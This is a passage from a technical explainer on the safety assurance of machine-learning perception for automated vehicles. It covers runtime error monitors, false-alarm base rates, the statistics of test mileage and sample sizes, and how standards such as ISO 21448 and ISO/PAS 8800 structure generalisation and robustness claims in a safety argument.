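Other monitors measure how far a new frame lies from the training data. One kind stores the features of training frames and calculates the new frame's distance from its nearest neighbours among them. To save memory and computation, a monitor can instead store only the lowest and highest value of each feature and flag any frame with a value outside those ranges. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, can also detect unfamiliar frames because it usually rebuilds them badly.

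These methods suit unfamiliar weather and some unfamiliar objects, but they can miss errors on images that look normal. In the lane-keeping study, an autoencoder caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather. It caught only 57% of the failures when deliberately badly trained models drove in sunshine, probably because the images still resembled the training data. The five-network ensemble caught 92% of these sunshine failures.

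Detecting unfamiliar inputs also depends on which features the detector examines. A deer may stand out in a network's early layers, which retain detail, but disappear in later layers trained to separate cars from pedestrians. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking whether the features the model normally relies on are active, and discarding the prediction if they are not. This could catch a confident prediction made without those features, even when the image looks normal.

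### Small changes and second opinions

A monitor can also alter the frame slightly, for example by compressing it, and run the model again. If the boxes move or vanish, the original detections were fragile. According to Ferreira and colleagues, researchers use this method mostly against adversarial perturbations, which often stop working when the image changes slightly. The method needs several runs of the network per frame and, like other stability checks, misses errors that persist when the image changes, such as the ignored deer. It would also raise false alarms about pedestrians whom the model detects correctly but with a score just above the threshold.

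Cross-checks compare a model's output with other evidence. If lidar returns show something solid where the camera model reports empty road, at least one of them is wrong. A second camera can reveal objects that the first one missed. Other checks look for pedestrians who vanish for one frame and reappear, or for bounding boxes of an impossible size. These methods can catch a confident error because they don't rely on the model's confidence. However, lidar can show that an object is there without showing what it is, heavy fog can impair both lidar and cameras, and comparing frames won't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never finds.

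*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a cross-check between different perception models with a separate monitor for unfamiliar scenes. Its evaluation is only qualitative so far, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Many monitors flag out-of-distribution inputs on the assumption that the model will fail on them. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should instead judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors. A model can handle a new scene correctly, making an alarm unnecessary, or fail on an image that looks familiar, including one with a tiny adversarial perturbation.

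One study tested whether detecting unfamiliar images would catch image classifiers' errors. It simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector using the known origin of each test image. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were corrupted or adversarial, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Good results on a benchmark of unknown objects, such as SegmentMeIfYouCan, therefore don't show that a monitor will catch a driving model's mistakes.

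*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from aviation, in which monitors checked a detector that finds runways in synthetic landing images. One monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail with those of the training images. The table shows the shares of wrong and of correct outputs that this monitor rejected, calculated from the paper's results.

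| Test images | Detector's error rate | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 20% | 19% |
| Light defocus blur | 24.6% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 76% | 79% |
| Light sensor noise | 31.9% | 100% | almost 100% |

In every row, the monitor rejected correct outputs about as often as wrong ones. It responded to the appearance of the image, which gave almost no information about whether the detector had failed. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because they are rare. That is reasonable for noise and fog, but not for the ordinary images. A monitor that used the detector's internal features did better on the ordinary images, rejecting 20% of errors and 8% of correct outputs. Both monitors combined with a check that the aircraft was within its operational design domain caught 48% of errors but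 also rejected 39% of correct outputs.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose a car processes 1,000,000 frames, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar frames and 5% of the others. The monitor would raise 950 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones.

| | Unfamiliar frames | Familiar frames | Total |
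|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 1.9%, are right. At ten frames per second, the drive lasts about 28 hours, with an alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. An alarm counts as right here if the frame was unfamiliar, so some of the 950 would be for scenes that the model handled correctly.

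Cheng, Branch and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, measured a similar effect in simulation. Their monitor reads the messages between the modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and predicts whether a collision will occur within three seconds. They aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate. At an intersection, 15.3% of all frames preceded a collision, as did 68.5% of the frames the monitor flagged. On a highway, 3.8% of all frames preceded a collision, as did only 24.8% of the flagged frames. The monitor was also less accurate on the highway, but the rarity of collisions explains most of the difference. If it had been as accurate there as at the intersection, about 32% of the flagged frames would have preceded a collision. Collisions on real roads are far rarer than in either setting.

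One remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row, but successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever causes one false alarm usually causes the next. Three in a row are therefore more common than the 0.0125% expected if false alarms were independent and occurred at a 5% rate. When Cheng and colleagues required three consecutive alarms from an earlier version of their monitor, the share of highway warnings that were right rose only from 37.3% to 39.1%. Their system ran at 20 frames per second, so three frames covered about a tenth of a second.

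### A monitor for missed objects

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor on real driving data and judged it against the detector's actual errors rather than the novelty of the inputs. The detector, CenterPoint, finds road users in lidar data from nuScenes. The monitor leaves the detector unchanged and summarises its internal features in each frame with five statistics, such as their mean and maximum. A small network uses the summaries of four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame.

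Yatbaz and colleagues trained this network on frames labelled by whether the detector had made an error. A frame counted as an error if there was no matching detection within 3 metres of a road user who was up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side. Of the 6,019 frames in the test set, 918 had an error.

| Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
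| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Low confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames where the model made errors. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that these frames tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is likely to have a high confidence score. Distance from the training data was somewhat informative, and a monitor trained on actual errors did better.

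The best version is far from usable as an alarm. To catch 95% of the error frames, it has to flag about 79% of all frames, and only 18% of its alarms are right, compared with 15% for random alarms. At a higher threshold, it catches half of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 23.9%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as one signal among several rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

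The test covers one detector and one dataset. It also uses the standard nuScenes split, in which training and test drives share many streets, so it doesn't show how the monitor would perform in an unfamiliar city.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

How a vehicle should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm causes. In the million-frame example, about 53 alarms are false for every correct one. Braking at every alarm would therefore be worthwhile only if braking at a correct alarm prevented, on average, more than 53 times the harm that braking at a false one causes.

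Slowing down is the mildest response. A reduction from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36% and gives the sensors more time to get a clearer view. Slowing has little downside on an empty street, but a car that repeatedly slows for no visible reason could be hit from behind, especially on a motorway.

Handing over requires a driver who is ready to take control. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a handover can be hazardous when the driver must react quickly. A driver who has stopped watching the road must first work out what is wrong. Frequent false alarms may also teach drivers to ignore the warning. In the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, any warning came too late to help. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, and a remote operator would also need time to understand the scene.

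Stopping may not be the safest response, as Ferreira and colleagues note for cars on a highway. A stationary car in a fast lane is an obstacle, and in a tunnel or at a junction it can block an ambulance. Pulling over is safer, but the car needs working perception to find a clear space, and the alarm may mean that its perception is unreliable. Switching to a simpler driving program has the same problem, because that program also has to locate other vehicles. A backup is most useful if it has its own sensors and can keep the car in its lane while it slows.

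After a warning, a car braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared still needs about 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and 5.1 seconds from 110 km/h. Cheng and colleagues' monitor gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds at the intersection and 4.2 seconds on the highway. The highway warning would be too short to stop from 110 km/h, though the car could lose most of its speed. Earlier warnings are harder to get right because more of the situations that look dangerous will end safely without intervention.

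Some responses don't change the car's speed. If the model can't distinguish a car from a truck, the software can pass the label "vehicle" to the planner, which is often enough. The car can also save flagged frames for people to label and add to the training data. A false alarm then wastes only storage and labelling time, so even a weak monitor can be useful here, although saving frames doesn't protect the car during that drive.

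## How much testing is enough?

How much testing a driving model needs depends mainly on how rare its failures must be. A few thousand labelled images can show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in ten. It takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do.

### From a safety target to 26,393 images

Pai works through the whole calculation for his sign detector. The detector is for taxiing aircraft, where the pilots remain the main safeguard, so its safety target is looser than a driverless car's would be.

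1. Safety target. The safety analysis rates a failed warning as minor, a class in which aviation guidance allows one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Missed signs get a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this on the assumption of two signs and four hours per flight, which leaves 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
2. Detection window. The system checks 12 images and needs six detections, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*i*</sup> for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
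3. Largest tolerable error. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 at *p* = 0.124.
4. Required miss rate in the test. Pai sets it at 0.1 to leave a margin of 0.024. At exactly 0.1, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.
5. Sample size. The test needs enough images to make it very unlikely that a network with a true miss rate above 0.124 scores 0.1 or better by luck.

The last step uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the error rate in a random sample of *n* images differs from the true rate by more than a tolerance *ε*:

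P(difference > *ε*) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>

If this probability may be at most *δ*, solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Pai uses half the margin as the tolerance, so *ε* = 0.012, and chooses *δ* = 0.001. The test then needs 7.6 / 0.000288, or 26,393 independent images. If the network misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2% with 99.9% confidence, which is below 12.4%.

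Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images. Pai calls the count pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data. The normal approximation he suggests instead would need only about 6,800 images with the same settings.

Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for rare failures because it requires so many test images. If a single missed image caused a failure, the network could miss only 2 in 10,000 images, and testing to a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would require 380 million test images. The 12-image vote keeps the number Pai needs small, but it helps only if the misses are scattered.

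*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a similar calculation for cars, using an example about automatic emergency braking from the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. Engineers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system and require the hazardous event to be rarer than that. This maximum rate determines how many kilometres of data they must collect at each speed limit.

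### Twelve frames of the same sign

A camera running at ten frames per second records 26,393 frames in 44 minutes, but these are far from independent. If glare hides a sign in one frame, it probably hides the sign in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

By a standard approximation, 12 frames from the same approach are equivalent to 12 / (1 + 11*ρ*) independent images, where *ρ* is the correlation between the errors on any two of those frames.

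| Correlation *ρ* | Worth of 12 frames | Approaches needed | Frames to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 images | 2,200 | 26,400 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 images | 4,600 | 55,400 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 images | 14,300 | 171,600 |
| 1 | 1 image | 26,400 | 316,700 |

A team that doesn't know the correlation can use the last row, because Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the average error of each approach. The approaches must still be independent of one another, and a thousand approaches to one sign on one morning are not, because they share the same light, paint and background. A thousand drives through the same junction have the same problem, so new places usually add more evidence than new frames.

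### When a test finds no failures

For rare failures, there is a simpler rule. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Zero failures in *n* trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a team needs 29,956 trials without a failure, or roughly 30,000.

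A trial can be a whole approach to a sign instead of a single frame. Demonstrating Pai's target of 2 in 10,000 would then take about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, however similar the frames within each approach are.

The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A system better than the limit can still be likely to fail the test. In 30,000 trials, a system that fails once in 20,000 on average has only a 22% chance of having no failures, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. A team can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. For the same limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 47,000 trials to allow one failure and 63,000 to allow two. The team has to choose the length in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the system passes would weaken the guarantee.

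### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known application to driving is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report that treats each mile as a trial and uses American crash figures for 2013 as the benchmark.

| Human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
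|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

All the figures assume 95% confidence. The last column also assumes that the cars really are 20% safer and that the test has an 80% chance of showing it. For deaths, that chance would fall to 50% if the test covered 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

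Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's own safety comparison covers 170 million driverless miles, which is more than every figure in the table for injuries and crashes but less than every figure for deaths.

Within days of the RAND report, safety engineers were debating its choice of benchmark. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that the test would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. In a reply with the same title, Thomas (2016) added that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

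Bishop's proposal makes the test practical, but it assumes that the mix of crashes stays similar. Airbags don't protect pedestrians, so a car that avoided nearly all parking scrapes but sometimes failed to detect people at night could crash less often than human drivers and still kill more people.

### Choosing the hard cases

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety, and listed simulation and scenario tests among the methods that could supplement it. These methods save effort by skipping uneventful miles. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) measure how much a set of test drives has covered by sorting the recorded drives into scenario classes and calculating what share of the possible classes appears.

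Covering every class is difficult because the number of classes grows quickly with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features, such as oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian and a left turn, give eight combinations. Twenty give more than a million, although some are impossible.

Another approach is to make rare situations common in the simulator and correct for this afterwards. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) draws test cases from measured distributions of traffic behaviour but favours the extremes. In *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), plain random sampling produced a rare event in 5.6 of every 10,000 cases, while the paper's method produced one in about 336, or 60 times as many.

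At these rates, finding 100 rare events takes about 3,000 simulated cases instead of 179,000. The tester then gives each event a smaller weight to undo the bias. If all 100 events had equal weight and the car failed in ten of them, its failure rate from such events in ordinary driving would be 10% of 0.056%, or about 6 in 100,000.

Any error in the recorded frequencies affects this estimate, as does any difference between simulated and real sensors. The simulator contains only the kinds of situation that its designers thought of or found in recordings. Such tests are therefore good for measuring how often a car fails in known rare situations, but poor for discovering new ones.

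### Evidence covers only what the team sampled

All these bounds assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the situations the car will meet in use. Suppose a team completes 30,000 encounters without a failure, all in dry weather, but 1% of encounters in use will be in snow. The test supports an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate in dry weather, but provides no bound for snow. In the worst case, the car fails in every encounter in snow, and its overall failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the target.

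A known mismatch between test conditions and driving conditions can be corrected. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each test result by how common its conditions are in use relative to the test. If snow makes up 20% of the test but 1% of driving, a failure in snow counts as one-twentieth of a failure. The team must know both frequencies, and the method can't work for conditions that the test leaves out.

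A test sample with the right proportions can still hide a fault. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, warn that test data tend to share the biases of the training data. They trained a network on street scenes and looked for internal features that responded to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. Ten such features were active in 80 to 85% of cases when that half was visible, but in only 5 to 25% when the researchers masked it. This suggests a weakness that an overall score could conceal if few people in the test images stood behind parked cars, although the experiment doesn't show how many pedestrians the network missed as a result of the masking.

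### Kinds of event that nobody has met yet

Teams can estimate how much their sample has missed, even without knowing what it is. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use to judge how many animal species a survey has overlooked. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds seen exactly once in *n* encounters, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about

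*f*<sub>1</sub> / *n*

Suppose a fleet records 10,000 encounters with unusual objects, and 40 kinds of object, perhaps including a sofa, a bear and a loose wheel, appear only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be with a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If we remove one encounter at random from the list, its kind is missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 40 single sightings, which has a probability of 0.4%. Roughly the same probability applies to the next encounter, because it relates to the full list in almost the same way as the removed encounter relates to the other 9,999.

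A new kind of object doesn't always cause a failure. Abrecht and colleagues point out that not every rare case is difficult, even if the developers never saw it. But if the car in this example mishandled one in ten new kinds, these alone would cause failures in 4 of 10,000 encounters, four times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The estimate is also much less certain than it looks. A standard upper bound, which Li and colleagues use for comparison, adds a margin of (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/*δ*)/*n*) to the estimate. With 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.4% has an upper bound of 5.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.4 points would take about 1.6 million encounters.

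Li and colleagues developed a tighter bound on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, so an unfamiliar object that the system handles correctly doesn't count. The bound stays valid even if a team checks it after every trial and stops testing when it is low enough. They tested it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, not on driving. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%, which is far too high a limit for a car.

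The result also depends on how finely the team sorts its encounters. If it uses kinds as narrow as "deer at night" rather than "animal", many more kinds will appear only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) studied this with data from wearable motion sensors. Defining states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, as well as the wearer's activity, raised the number of distinct states from 14 to 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. For a driving model, the division should separate situations the model might handle differently, but nobody knows in advance which situations those are.

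### Why more driving may not help

The distribution of driving situations has a long tail, with many kinds of events that are individually rare but together make up a noticeable share of the total. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) reports that an automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs found only 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, that met the criteria for rare, challenging scenarios. A final round of filtering reduced the share to 0.03%.

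How quickly testing uncovers these events depends on the shape of the tail. In the two invented cases below, rare kinds of event make up 1% of all encounters. One case has 1,000 such kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the other has a million, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The table gives the probability that the next encounter is of a rare kind not yet seen.

| Encounters so far | 1,000 rare kinds | 1 million rare kinds |
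|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.37% | 0.999% |
| 1 million | 0.00005% | 0.99% |

In the first case, a million encounters reveal practically every rare kind, and the team can fix the failures one by one. In the second, the same effort reveals about 10,000 kinds, but fixing them removes only a hundredth of the risk because nearly all later surprises will be of new kinds. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises this possibility as an objection to relying on scenario catalogues. With a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards could cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

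A model that generalises can do better than the table suggests, because one rule, such as stopping for anything large in the lane, covers thousands of kinds of object. The team then has to test the rule on kinds of object it did not use to develop it. But Li and colleagues note that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any sample could do unlimited damage.

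### Random noise and the worst case

Testers can also use sampling to measure robustness, by adding different random noise to many copies of a frame and counting the failures. If a detector finds a pedestrian in all 1,000 noisy copies, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it would miss her under at most 0.3% of such noise patterns.

This is a failure rate, and strict local robustness allows no failures. A high-definition frame has so many permitted variants that 0.3% of them is still a number with more than four million digits, and an adversarial search might find one of the harmful ones. Testing more random samples lowers the maximum failure rate the test can guarantee, but never to zero.

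A thousand noisy versions of one frame still show only one pedestrian on one street, so they can't replace additional scenes. A team that wants to know how often its detector is fragile in traffic needs many independent frames as well as many variants of each. It could also run an adversarial search on every frame and count a frame as failed if the search succeeds. No successes in 30,000 independent frames would show that this search succeeds on at most 1 frame in 10,000, but a better search might succeed on many more.

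### After a software update

Strictly, a test result applies only to the tested version. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, so a new version can fail on scenes that the old one handled correctly. Schallau and colleagues call it infeasible to repeat billions of miles of driving for every software update. Kalra and Paddock expect that, as the cars improve, even verifying changes in performance will take many millions of miles.

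Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. A version with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If a team tests 14 such versions, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 51%.

The Good–Turing estimate of new kinds of object on the road is still valid after a software update, because it depends on the traffic and not on the software. But an update can change how the software fails, so an earlier estimate of new kinds of failure no longer applies.

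Recordings can also save labelling work. A team can run both versions of a detector on 30,000 new, independent frames and label only those where their outputs differ. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two disagree. If they disagree on 100 frames and the new version is right on all of them, the team can say with 95% confidence that the update introduced errors in at most 1 frame in 10,000. If earlier tests showed, also with 95% confidence, that the old version's error rate was at most 1 in 10,000, the new version's rate is at most 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. This limit gets looser with each update checked this way, so the team needs to run a full test again after a few updates.

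This comparison works for a detector's output on recorded frames. It can't show how the whole car will behave, because a different decision changes what the car meets afterwards. It would also have missed the fault Waymo described in its school-bus recall, where a change to the prediction software made an older part of the system start the car moving.

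## How do the two properties enter a safety argument?

A detector's test scores are evidence of safety only if a team can show how the detector's errors would affect the car. The team shows this in an assurance argument, which is a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument needs separate claims for generalisation and robustness, because they fail for different reasons and need different evidence.

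### Why a perception score is not a safety claim

Suppose a detector misses two pedestrians, one on the road 20 metres ahead and one behind a fence 90 metres away. Recall counts both misses equally, but only the miss on the road is likely to cause a collision. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out that a standard training loss has the same problem, because it doesn't reflect that labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck. Safety engineers instead typically calculate risk by multiplying how often an event happens by how severe its consequences are.

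A hazard can also remain when the detector scores perfectly. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, analyse a hypothetical scene in which a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles. If she is fully hidden, the camera can't show her, so missing her is not a detection error. The hazard is driving too fast to stop when she appears. Suppose she appears 15 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h it stops within about 10 metres, but from 50 km/h it needs about 23 metres. The most direct remedy is to require the car to slow down beside parked vehicles, but testing the detector would not reveal the need for this requirement.

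### Hazards without a fault

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a software bug or a failed chip. But a detector can miss a pedestrian even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers such hazards, which come from inadequate performance.

Abrecht and colleagues explain the standard's chain of events with a stop sign. The sign detector's sensitivity to small changes is a functional insufficiency, and an adversarial patch placed in the scene is the triggering condition. The detector misses the sign, which is an output insufficiency, and the car may then drive into the junction without stopping, which is hazardous behaviour. The car can still stop despite the missed detection if, for example, its map also records the sign.

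The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Developers try to find as many hazardous scenarios as they can and make them safe. They must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and monitor the system in use in case they misjudged that risk. The pickup towed backwards in Phoenix was probably a triggering condition that Waymo did not know about until two of its cars hit the truck.

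Poor generalisation and poor robustness both fit this chain. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, give them as examples of performance insufficiencies. The hidden pedestrian case involves a specification insufficiency, because nobody specified what the car should do about areas it can't see into. Training the model to generalise better or be more robust would not fix that omission.

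### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 was not written specifically for machine learning. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 extends both earlier standards with a model of how AI errors arise, a life cycle for AI safety work, and guidance on deriving requirements, managing datasets, testing and monitoring in use.

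According to the draft, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for one set of detailed requirements. It therefore focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and an annex gives an example structure. It does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues see this as a gap, because the published specification requires teams to trace AI requirements back to vehicle safety but gives no specific method for doing so. A team can follow the process and still choose a recall target that has little to do with collisions.

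Nolte and colleagues also note that product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards. It therefore matters which software a standard covers. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as one whose inferences are not completely determined by human knowledge, which includes a learned detector but excludes a program of fixed rules. The European Union's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include complex rule-based software.

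These documents are still changing. The European Commission amended its approval rules for fully automated vehicles in March 2026, and by June ISO's catalogue listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### From missing data to a failure

In Burton's more detailed account of learned models, a cause such as missing training data leaves an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition exposes it, and the model produces an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure if later processing does not compensate for it enough to prevent an unsafe action.

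Abrecht and colleagues mention, for example, that wheelchair users are less common in traffic than walking pedestrians. If the training data contain too few wheelchair users, the detector may learn to rely on the shape of a standing person and so miss a wheelchair user crossing the road. If a lidar check detects an obstacle and the car brakes, the error does not become a failure.

To define failure precisely, Burton uses a contract:

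for every input *i*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *M*(*i*) is the system's output for input *i*. If the input meets the assumptions *A*, the output must meet the guarantees *G*. The contract doesn't restrict the output when the assumptions don't hold, so a team also needs to argue that they will hold on the road.

Since no realistic system meets such a contract for every input, Burton sets an acceptance criterion *AC*, the lowest acceptable probability that the guarantees hold. A team estimates the failure rate *λ* from tests:

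*λ* = (test inputs that meet *A* but violate *G*) / (test inputs that meet *A*)

It then checks that 1 − *λ* is at least *AC*. The formula counts all test inputs equally, so the estimate is fair only if the test contains each condition in about the same proportion as the operational design domain (ODD).

Burton groups the supporting evidence into four categories.

1. Direct measurement of the failure rate, for example on a representative set of tests.
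2. Evaluation of particular insufficiencies, such as sensitivity to noise, failures in one kind of weather, or errors that occur in successive frames.
3. Measures during operation, such as cross-checks between sensors. Their main metric is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous errors they detect.
4. Measures during design, such as better training data, a different model or a narrower ODD.

Generalisation belongs in the first two categories. The overall failure rate on new inputs measures average generalisation, and separate results for each condition show where it is poor. Robustness tests belong in the second category. Burton doesn't expect any category to be sufficient alone. Even with all four, the team has to infer from limited tests that the failure rate on the road will be acceptable. He calls this inference a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible.

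### A contract for a pedestrian detector

Burton's example requires a system to detect each pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of *N* images, reliably and accurately enough to avoid a collision. He doesn't specify the numbers, so the values below are invented to show how a team might choose them.

- Assumptions: the car is on a city street at no more than 50 km/h, visibility is at least 150 metres, and at least half of the pedestrian's body is in view.
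- Guarantees: while a pedestrian is on the road within 50 metres, the detector finds her in at least six of any ten successive frames and places her within half a metre of her true position.

At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the car travels 14 metres in ten frames. Firm braking takes another 16 metres, which leaves about 20 of the 50 metres for the rest of the system to respond. The contract can't protect someone who steps out much closer to the car, so the vehicle also needs a rule about speed.

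The acceptance criterion should come from a limit on harm. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one collision caused by a failed detection per 10 million kilometres, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 500 kilometres. That gives 20,000 encounters for each tolerated collision. If half of the failures end in a collision, the detector may fail in two of those encounters. That is 1 in 10,000, so *AC* is 0.9999.

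AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components, works from the vehicle down to the model in a similar way. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: setting the scope, deriving requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds its claims and evidence to the safety case. The requirements stage should produce at least one requirement for performance and one for robustness.

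### One detector, two claims

The table divides the argument for the pedestrian detector into two claims. Most of the causes and measures listed come from Burton's analysis of such a detector.

| | Generalisation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector meets the contract for new pedestrians and streets throughout the ODD | Within stated limits, small changes to the image do not make it lose a pedestrian it has found |
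| Cause of failure | The training data omit or under-represent part of the ODD | The network is too sensitive to small changes |
| Triggering condition | A wheelchair user crosses the road | Dirt on the lens slightly blurs the image |
| Design measure | A balanced training set | Adversarial training, or training on damaged images |
| Metric | Coverage of the ODD, and failure rate in new recordings for each condition | Share of detections that survive each change, and the size of change that a proof covers |
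| Runtime measure | Comparison with another sensor | A robustness certificate for the current frame |

The only design metric Burton lists for generalisation is coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). Coverage measures the data, and a detector could be trained on thousands of wheelchair users and still miss them. The safety argument must therefore also include the detector's failure rates on new recordings.

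Burton's runtime measure for robustness is a certificate that would prove how much the current frame could change without altering the output. According to Paterson and colleagues, such proofs do not yet scale to the large networks in many industrial applications, so a check for pedestrians who vanish between frames is more practical.

Abrecht and colleagues list 14 safety concerns that are useful for finding gaps in both claims. Leakage between training and test data, changes in traffic over time and a switch to a different camera all weaken the evidence for generalisation. Brittleness, their term for large changes in output after small changes in input, concerns robustness. A measure that helps one claim can also harm the other. Adversarial training may lower accuracy on clean images, and Abrecht and colleagues note that it can also reduce robustness to some corruptions, so a team that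 uses it has to test both claims again.

AMLAS calls for checks on whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but its worked example shows how easily a team can accept weak evidence of relevance. The car is meant for British roads, while the images come from Germany and from a different camera. The example includes an argument that the camera is comparable, and images of signs that don't apply in Britain are removed, but the data still contain no British streets. Given how badly car detectors trained in Germany did in California, the claim that these data are relevant needs a test on British recordings.

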